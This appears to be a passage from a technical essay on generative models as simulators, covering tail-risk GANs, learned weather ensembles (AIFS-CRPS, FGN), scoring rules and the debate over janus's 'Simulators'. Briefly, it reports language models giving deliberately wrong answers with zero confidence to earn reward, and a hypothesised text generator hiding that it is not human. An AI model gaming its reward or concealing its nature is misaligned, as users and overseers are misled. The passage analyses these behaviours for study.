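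An explicit density can help more when it comes from the physics. For some collisions, physicists can compute the probability density of an event up to a constant, but each evaluation is slow. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (Bahl, Plehn and Revelli, 2026) trains a network to predict the slow part of the calculation from exact examples, and reports much larger gains than with generative networks, including in thinly populated tails. This doesn't conflict with the argument of Matchev and colleagues, because the training examples contain more information than samples alone. For a bell curve of known width, the exact density at two points determines the mean, while two samples leave a standard error of 0.71 times the width.

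### Training a generator on tail risk

Banks need to know how large their rare losses could be. Two common measures are value at risk, the loss that the worst 5% of outcomes reach or exceed, and expected shortfall, the average loss within that worst 5%. For a standard bell curve they are 1.64 and 2.06. In *Tail-GAN*, Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues (2023) point out that two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still have very different values at risk, so they train a generator of price movements directly on value at risk and expected shortfall.

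This is possible because some statistics have scores that work like proper scoring rules. Squared error, for example, scores a single stated number, and its expected value is lowest when that number is the mean. No such score exists for expected shortfall alone, but one exists for value at risk and expected shortfall together. Tail-GAN applies a set of trading strategies to each generated price path and computes the profit or loss. The discriminator estimates the two risk measures from these results, and the score compares its estimates with the profits and losses on real prices. The objective therefore rewards correct tail risks for the chosen strategies. Generators that match on these risks can score equally well even if they differ in every other respect.

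Cont and colleagues tested it on artificial prices for five assets and on Nasdaq prices for four large companies and a fund. The table gives the average relative error in the two risk measures on new data. Historical simulation uses the risk measures computed from past prices.

| Method | Artificial prices | Nasdaq prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error alone | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Historical simulation | 3.4% | 10.4% |
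| Tail-GAN | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| GAN with the Wasserstein objective | 21.3% | 26.9% |
| Tail-GAN trained only on holding single assets | 83.3% | 112.8% |

Tail-GAN was much better than the ordinary GAN but no better than historical simulation. On Nasdaq prices, the difference between Tail-GAN and historical simulation is far smaller than the variation between runs. The argument of Matchev and colleagues would lead us to expect this, since the generator learned from the same past prices. The full version of Tail-GAN also trained on strategies that buy and sell as prices move. The last row shows that without this training, the generator got the risks of those strategies badly wrong.

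The Nasdaq training data also contained few extreme events. The data consisted of 6,300 15-minute price paths from one month, with a new path starting every minute, so most of the paths overlapped. That month's trading periods fit about 440 non-overlapping 15-minute intervals, and about 22 intervals make up the worst 5%.

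## What a sample-only model lacks as a simulator of the world

Tail-GAN's price paths are a small simulation of a market, learned from past prices. A language model can simulate in a similar way. A user supplies the start of a conversation, and the program samples the next token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that models like GPT-3 are best understood as simulators. On this view the trained model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its texts are like objects that move according to those laws. An honest character and a liar can appear in the same rollout, so neither shows what the model itself is like.

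### The simulation objective

janus defines a strict simulation objective, which covers only models trained with a proper scoring rule to predict a single step at a time. The closer such a model gets to its optimum, the harder it becomes to distinguish its rollouts from the training data. This follows from the product of conditionals, since a model that states every conditional probability correctly also has the correct distribution over whole sequences. The rule has to be strictly proper, although janus writes only "proper", a description that also fits the zero-one score.

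Training on single steps matters as much as the scoring rule. During ordinary training, a language model predicts each token from the real text before it and never continues its own output. In the town with four kinds of day, training would test the model's rain forecast after a cloudy morning on 40% of days, however many cloudy mornings the model itself would generate. The model therefore can't lower its loss by moving to situations that are easier to predict.

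A GAN's generator gets feedback only on its own samples, so it determines which situations it is judged on. Neither the generator's loss nor the discriminator's shows how close the generator is to the true distribution. janus accepts that an ideal GAN would end up matching the data, but expects its failures before then to look different from those of a model trained with log-loss.

janus gives the example of a GAN that draws anime characters and always poses them with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and a badly drawn hand shows that a picture is generated. janus doesn't name the model or describe its training. *StyleGAN2 512px trained on Danbooru2019*, the page of another anime generator, lists extra training images of hands and figures among its changes, which suggests that its developers also found them difficult. janus then extrapolates to a powerful GAN that writes text,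 which might steer conversations away from any topic likely to reveal that it isn't human.

### Testing the explanation

The problem could arise because a GAN's generator gives only samples, or because it is trained against a critic of samples. A small calculation distinguishes between these two causes.

Suppose 40% of the drawings in the data show hands. A model draws everything else perfectly, but only one in a thousand of its hands is convincing, and further training doesn't improve them. Training can still adjust $h$, the share of its pictures that show hands. Under log-loss, the part of the expected loss that matters is

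$$-0.4\ln(0.001\,h) - 0.6\ln(1-h).$$

The factor 0.001 adds 2.8 nats to the expected log-loss whatever $h$ is, so it doesn't change the best value of $h$, which is exactly 0.4. A model trained on log-loss therefore draws hands as often as they appear in the data, and nearly all of the hands it draws look wrong.

With an ideal discriminator, a GAN's generator minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. That divergence is 0.276 nats if 40% of the generator's pictures show hands and 0.164 if none do, and the best share is practically zero. Hiding hands therefore lowers the generator's loss even when the discriminator is well trained.

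The energy score, which also needs only samples, gives a different answer. Let a bad hand be at distance $b$ from a good one, and let both be at distance $a$ from a picture without hands. If we treat pictures of the same kind as identical and ignore the rare convincing hand, the best share is

$$h = 0.4 - 0.2\,\frac{b}{a}.$$

If a bad hand is ten times closer to a good hand than to no hand at all, the best share is 0.38. If all three kinds of picture are equally far apart, the energy score reduces to the Brier score and the best share is 0.2.

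| Training objective | Best share of pictures with hands (40% in the data) |
|---|---|
| Log-loss | 40% |
| Energy score, bad hands close to good ones | 38% |
| Energy score, all kinds equally far apart | 20% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (GAN with an ideal discriminator) | practically 0% |

So a sample-only model doesn't have to leave out what it draws badly. The energy score penalizes it for every hand it omits, although the penalty depends on how distance is measured. Even adversarial training can avoid this fault. Under the Wasserstein objective, moving probability from a picture with a bad hand to one with a good hand adds less to the distance than moving it from a picture with no hand. With an ideal critic, the model again does best when 40% of its pictures include hands.

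The same thing has happened to models with explicit probabilities. Some of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested led language models to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Those rewards scored answers the models had produced themselves, so the models could earn more reward by making the task easier, much as the anime generator avoided drawing hands.

A mild form of the extrapolation to text also holds. Suppose a generator for the town gives rain a 90% chance after cloud, instead of 60%, and can't correct this. The Jensen-Shannon divergence over whole days is then lowest when 36% of its mornings are cloudy, while log-loss is still lowest at 40%.

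However, the effect comes from the generator's weaknesses and fades as they disappear. If half of the hands in the first example were convincing, the GAN's best share would be 32%. janus's stronger claim, that a very capable generator would systematically conceal what it is, holds only if the generator remains bad at something its discriminator can still detect.

CALM, the sample-only language model of Shao and colleagues, meets the strict simulation objective as janus defines it, because it is trained with a strictly proper score to predict each chunk of text from the real text before it. The definition excludes GANs, but it does not require a model to provide a density.

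### Simulators that scientists already use

Most simulators in science are implicit models. An epidemic simulator draws random contacts between people and random infections from those contacts. The probability that it produces exactly 30 reported cases on Friday is a sum over every chain of infections that could lead to 30 reports, and nobody can list them all. Particle collision simulators have the same problem, with a long series of random decays and detector effects in place of infections. Researchers fit and test these programs with the classifiers and ratio estimates described earlier.

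Weather forecasting is a familiar example of a sample-only model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), many times from slightly different starting states, with random changes to the model's physics. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain in a town, the forecast chance of rain there is 30%. The runs, together called an ensemble, are samples, and the system has no formula for the probability of a particular weather map.

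This is strong evidence that a useful simulator doesn't need a density. But people trust a physical simulator partly because they wrote down the mechanism and can check its parts separately. A learned simulator lacks this support, so trust in it depends more on its training objective and its test results. Learned weather models are a good test case because new observations arrive every few hours.

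### Weather models trained on the CRPS

The first successful learned weather models minimized squared error, so their forecasts were close to an average of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, the average shows a weak storm spread over both routes, and these models' maps became blurrier the further ahead they forecast. To get distinct possible futures, two groups trained networks on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

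*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's version. The network takes the weather now and six hours ago, together with random noise, and produces one possible outcome for the weather six hours ahead. Running it again with new noise gives another. Training scores a small group of these outcomes against ECMWF's records of the weather at that time, for each location and variable. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's version, functional generative networks (FGN).

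| | AIFS-CRPS | FGN |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 229 million parameters | Four networks of about 180 million each |
| Noise for each step | Separate values at every point of an internal grid | One list of 32 numbers for the whole globe |
| Samples per training forecast | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Longest rollout in training | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Time for one 15-day forecast | 1 to 4 minutes, depending on resolution | Under 1 minute |

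Both use a version of the CRPS that corrects for the small number of samples. Lang and colleagues found a flaw in the fully corrected version. If one of two samples equals the outcome exactly, the score is zero wherever the other sample lies, because its distance from the outcome and its distance from the first sample cancel. They therefore mix in 5% of the uncorrected score, which gives a penalty of 0.125 when the other sample is 10 degrees away. This mix introduces a slight bias towards overconfidence. In the earlier example, where 10 degrees has a 60% chance and 20 degrees a 40% chance, the best-scoring forecast gives 10 degrees a 60.3% chance.

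Scoring each location separately leaves a larger theoretical gap, because it doesn't reward a model for getting the relationships between locations right. In the town example, a model that makes 40% of mornings cloudy and 30% of afternoons rainy, but draws the two independently, gets a perfect score on each. However, only 12% of its days have a cloudy morning and a rainy afternoon, instead of the correct 24%. The sum of the separate scores is proper for the joint distribution but not strictly proper, so these weather models don't fully meet janus's objective even for one step.

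FGN nevertheless gets many of these connections right. Alet and colleagues tested this by scoring forecasts averaged over regions of different sizes, because the averages depend on how errors at neighbouring points are correlated. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better on average than that of GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, which learned the joint distribution directly. They speculate that FGN learns these connections because all the randomness in its roughly 87 million output values comes from 32 numbers that affect the entire globe, so the network can't easily vary one place independently of its neighbours. This doesn't guarantee that the connections will be right.

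Those 32 numbers also make FGN an extreme case of a sample-only model. Like the GAN generators described earlier, it has far fewer noise dimensions than outputs, so its log-loss on a single step would almost certainly be infinite, even though it forecasts better than the diffusion model.

### How good the forecasts are

Lang and colleagues compared AIFS-CRPS with the IFS ensemble from February to September 2024, using 50 runs of each. For most quantities in the lower and middle atmosphere, AIFS-CRPS scored 5% to 20% better. It did worse high in the atmosphere, from about 100 hectopascals upwards, where errors had been given little weight in training. The higher-resolution version also forecast rainfall better than the IFS for about the first eight days of the 15-day forecasts, but worse towards the end. Although the longest training rollout was three days, forecasts two to six weeks ahead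 were competitive with those of the physics-based system.

FGN and GenCast were compared on the weather of 2023, with 56 runs each. FGN had the better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast time, by 6.5% on average. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's were two days ahead. Some of that advantage came from FGN's shorter time step, which makes cyclones easier to follow, but a version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour step was still more accurate than GenCast beyond two days.

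A forecaster also wants the spread of an ensemble to match its errors. If the runs typically differ from their average by 2 degrees, the average should typically miss the real temperature by about 2 degrees. FGN's spread nearly matched its errors at all forecast times. The AIFS-CRPS runs were spread too widely outside the tropics, especially for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the starting states, which they took from the IFS ensemble. ECMWF widens the differences between those states to suit the physics-based model, whose errors are larger. In early tests, smaller differences improved the match.

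ECMWF put an ensemble based on this method into operation in July 2025, and Google released WeatherNext 2, a forecasting model built on FGN, in November 2025.

### What is still missing

Without a density, forecasters can't compute the log-loss of the weather that occurred. For a single event, they can use the share of runs in which it happens as its probability, but this works badly when the share is zero. If none of 50 runs goes above 40 degrees and the real temperature does, the log-loss is infinite. A common repair is to add one imaginary run with the event and one without, which gives a probability of 1/52 and a log-loss of 3.95 nats. However, a model that gave the event a one in a million chance would usually get this same score, and a model that gave it a 1% chance would get it about three times in five. For an entire weather map, the share can't be used at all, because practically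 no run matches the map exactly.

The CRPS avoids this problem but, like the energy score in general, penalizes a model only lightly for leaving out possible outcomes. Anyone who needs a model to be penalized heavily for ruling out a disaster needs a different score from the one these models were trained on.

Updating on new observations is also harder with a sample-only model. One method is rejection sampling, which keeps only the runs that agree with the latest measurements, but when there are many measurements, almost no runs agree with all of them. A density would only help forecasters compare weather states they had already found.

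Both learned systems rely on a separate process to incorporate new measurements. In this process, called data assimilation, weather services combine a previous forecast with millions of measurements to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Alet and colleagues take the resulting estimates as given. Lang and colleagues point out that their model depends on ECMWF's physics-based system for both its starting states and its training data, and that attempts to learn data assimilation from observations had not yet beaten the physics-based methods.

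Third, a sample-only model lacks a direct measure of how surprising an outcome is. For one temperature, a forecaster can check where the outcome falls among the runs. If the model is right, the outcome should lie outside the range of 50 runs about 3.9% of the time, since each of the 51 values is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. An outcome outside the range is unusual, but the check doesn't show whether its chance was one in a hundred or one in a billion. It can also miss a map that is bizarre as a whole even though each of its temperatures is ordinary. A density would give one number for the whole map, but that number may be a poor guide to what is unfamiliar, since a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave high density to pictures of house numbers.

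### Errors that build up

A strictly proper score on single steps doesn't guarantee a good rollout, because a real model never reaches the optimum. For log-loss, the damage has a limit. The KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, and a result called Pinsker's inequality states that the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most

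$$\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps has 60 steps. If each step adds 0.001 nats of excess log-loss, the total is 0.06 nats, and the model's probability for any event in the rollout is wrong by at most about 17 percentage points. After 2,000 steps, this limit reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the error.

The inequality limits how often rollouts go wrong, but not how badly. Once a rollout reaches a state that never occurs in the data, the model is predicting from a history that never appeared in training, and its next error may take the rollout further away. This is consistent with janus's comparison with physics, since a simulation that runs on slightly wrong laws will drift away from reality.

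The CRPS gives no similar limit. A model that puts all its probability on 20.001 degrees when the temperature is always exactly 20 has a CRPS of only 0.001, although the two distributions don't overlap. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, such small errors can grow.

Lang and colleagues ran into this kind of problem. Their network predicts a change, which the program adds to the current state. To move a storm, the network has to cancel it exactly at its old position, and any imperfection leaves a trace that becomes part of the next input. In long forecasts, these traces accumulated and made smooth pressure contours wiggly. To repair this, they blurred the current state to a grid of roughly 300 kilometres before adding the change, so that small traces disappear at every step, though a slight excess of fine detail remained.

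FGN has a related flaw, a faint honeycomb pattern that can appear in its forecasts of humidity high in the atmosphere and follows the network's internal grid. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 noise numbers may be slightly too few, which would make neighbouring points vary together more than they should. More seriously, one of their networks produced some unstable rollouts. They found this by checking how much fine and coarse detail its forecasts for 2022 contained, then discarded the network and trained another from a different random start.

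Both groups also trained their models on rollouts, in which the network makes several steps in a row, each from its own previous output, and the CRPS compares every step with the real weather at that time. Unlike the single-step objective, this adjusts each step partly for its effect on later ones. It still doesn't reward a model for drifting towards calm, easily predicted weather, because the dates are fixed and such a model would score worse on every day when a storm occurred. Alet and colleagues found rollout training helpful but not essential.

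Video world models face the same difficulty over far more steps. They generate the next frames of a scene from earlier frames and often from a user's actions, and developers use them to build interactive environments and train robots. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, released in January 2025, include both main types. One is a diffusion model that learns to remove noise from compressed video, and the other turns video into discrete tokens and predicts them with log-loss, as a language model does. The second type can compute probabilities only for the tokens, and many different videos can share the same tokens. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene frame by frame in response to the user's actions, and users receive pictures without probabilities. At 24 frames a second, a minute of video has 1,440 frames. If each frame had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the scene permanently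 off course, only about 24% of one-minute rollouts would stay on course.

### The dispute over the word "simulator"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that language models are trained to predict text, which is harder than imitating it. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that predicts text from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Yudkowsky concludes that log-loss requires more of a model than a GAN's objective does, and that nothing limits a good predictor to the intelligence of the people it predicts.

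His example also exposes a weakness of next-token models as simulators. The number 3,127, for instance, is the product of 53 and 59. A model that can list the 21 two-digit primes but can't factor minimizes its expected log-loss by giving each prime the same probability. The prime it samples is then a correct factor only 2 times in 21, so most of its rollouts contain an error. A sample-only generator can use its noise to pick two primes, such as 53 and 59, multiply them, and print all three numbers correctly every time.

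janus replied that a predictor becomes a simulator when a program repeatedly samples from it. The two terms then describe different things, the network that states probabilities and the process that uses them to extend a text. Another commenter objected that predicting all text perfectly is a task of unlimited difficulty, so its difficulty reveals little about what a finite network learns. Both replies seem right to me as far as they go, but neither helps with the primes, where the sampled text is wrong because the prediction was too hard.

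In his critical review of janus's essay, Oliver Habryka goes further and says that "the core thesis is wrong". His main point is that low log-loss doesn't require a network to imitate, step by step, the process that produced its data. A model given a hard arithmetic problem probably just tries to solve it, without first simulating the person who wrote it down. He also blames the essay for bad forecasts, such as the belief that language models could never surpass people because they only simulate them. violet hour cites Habryka's review along with a more qualified criticism by Turner, who credits the essay with exposing a large gap in earlier speculation about AI but doesn't find it useful to think of language models as simulating things.

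Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't run a simulation forward inside the network, and he allowed that janus could have chosen a better word. But he defended the observation that training on prediction produced something earlier theories of AI had not anticipated. Habryka answered that much of the essay makes sense only if "simulation" means stepping a process through time. Other commenters applied that meaning to the rollout, where the text is the state and each new token is a step, without making any claim about the network's internal workings.

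Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people who stress next-token prediction confuse the task that shaped a system with what the system is. Likewise, a good CRPS for AIFS-CRPS or FGN shows that the model's samples match the weather well, but not that the network has learned the physics that produces it.
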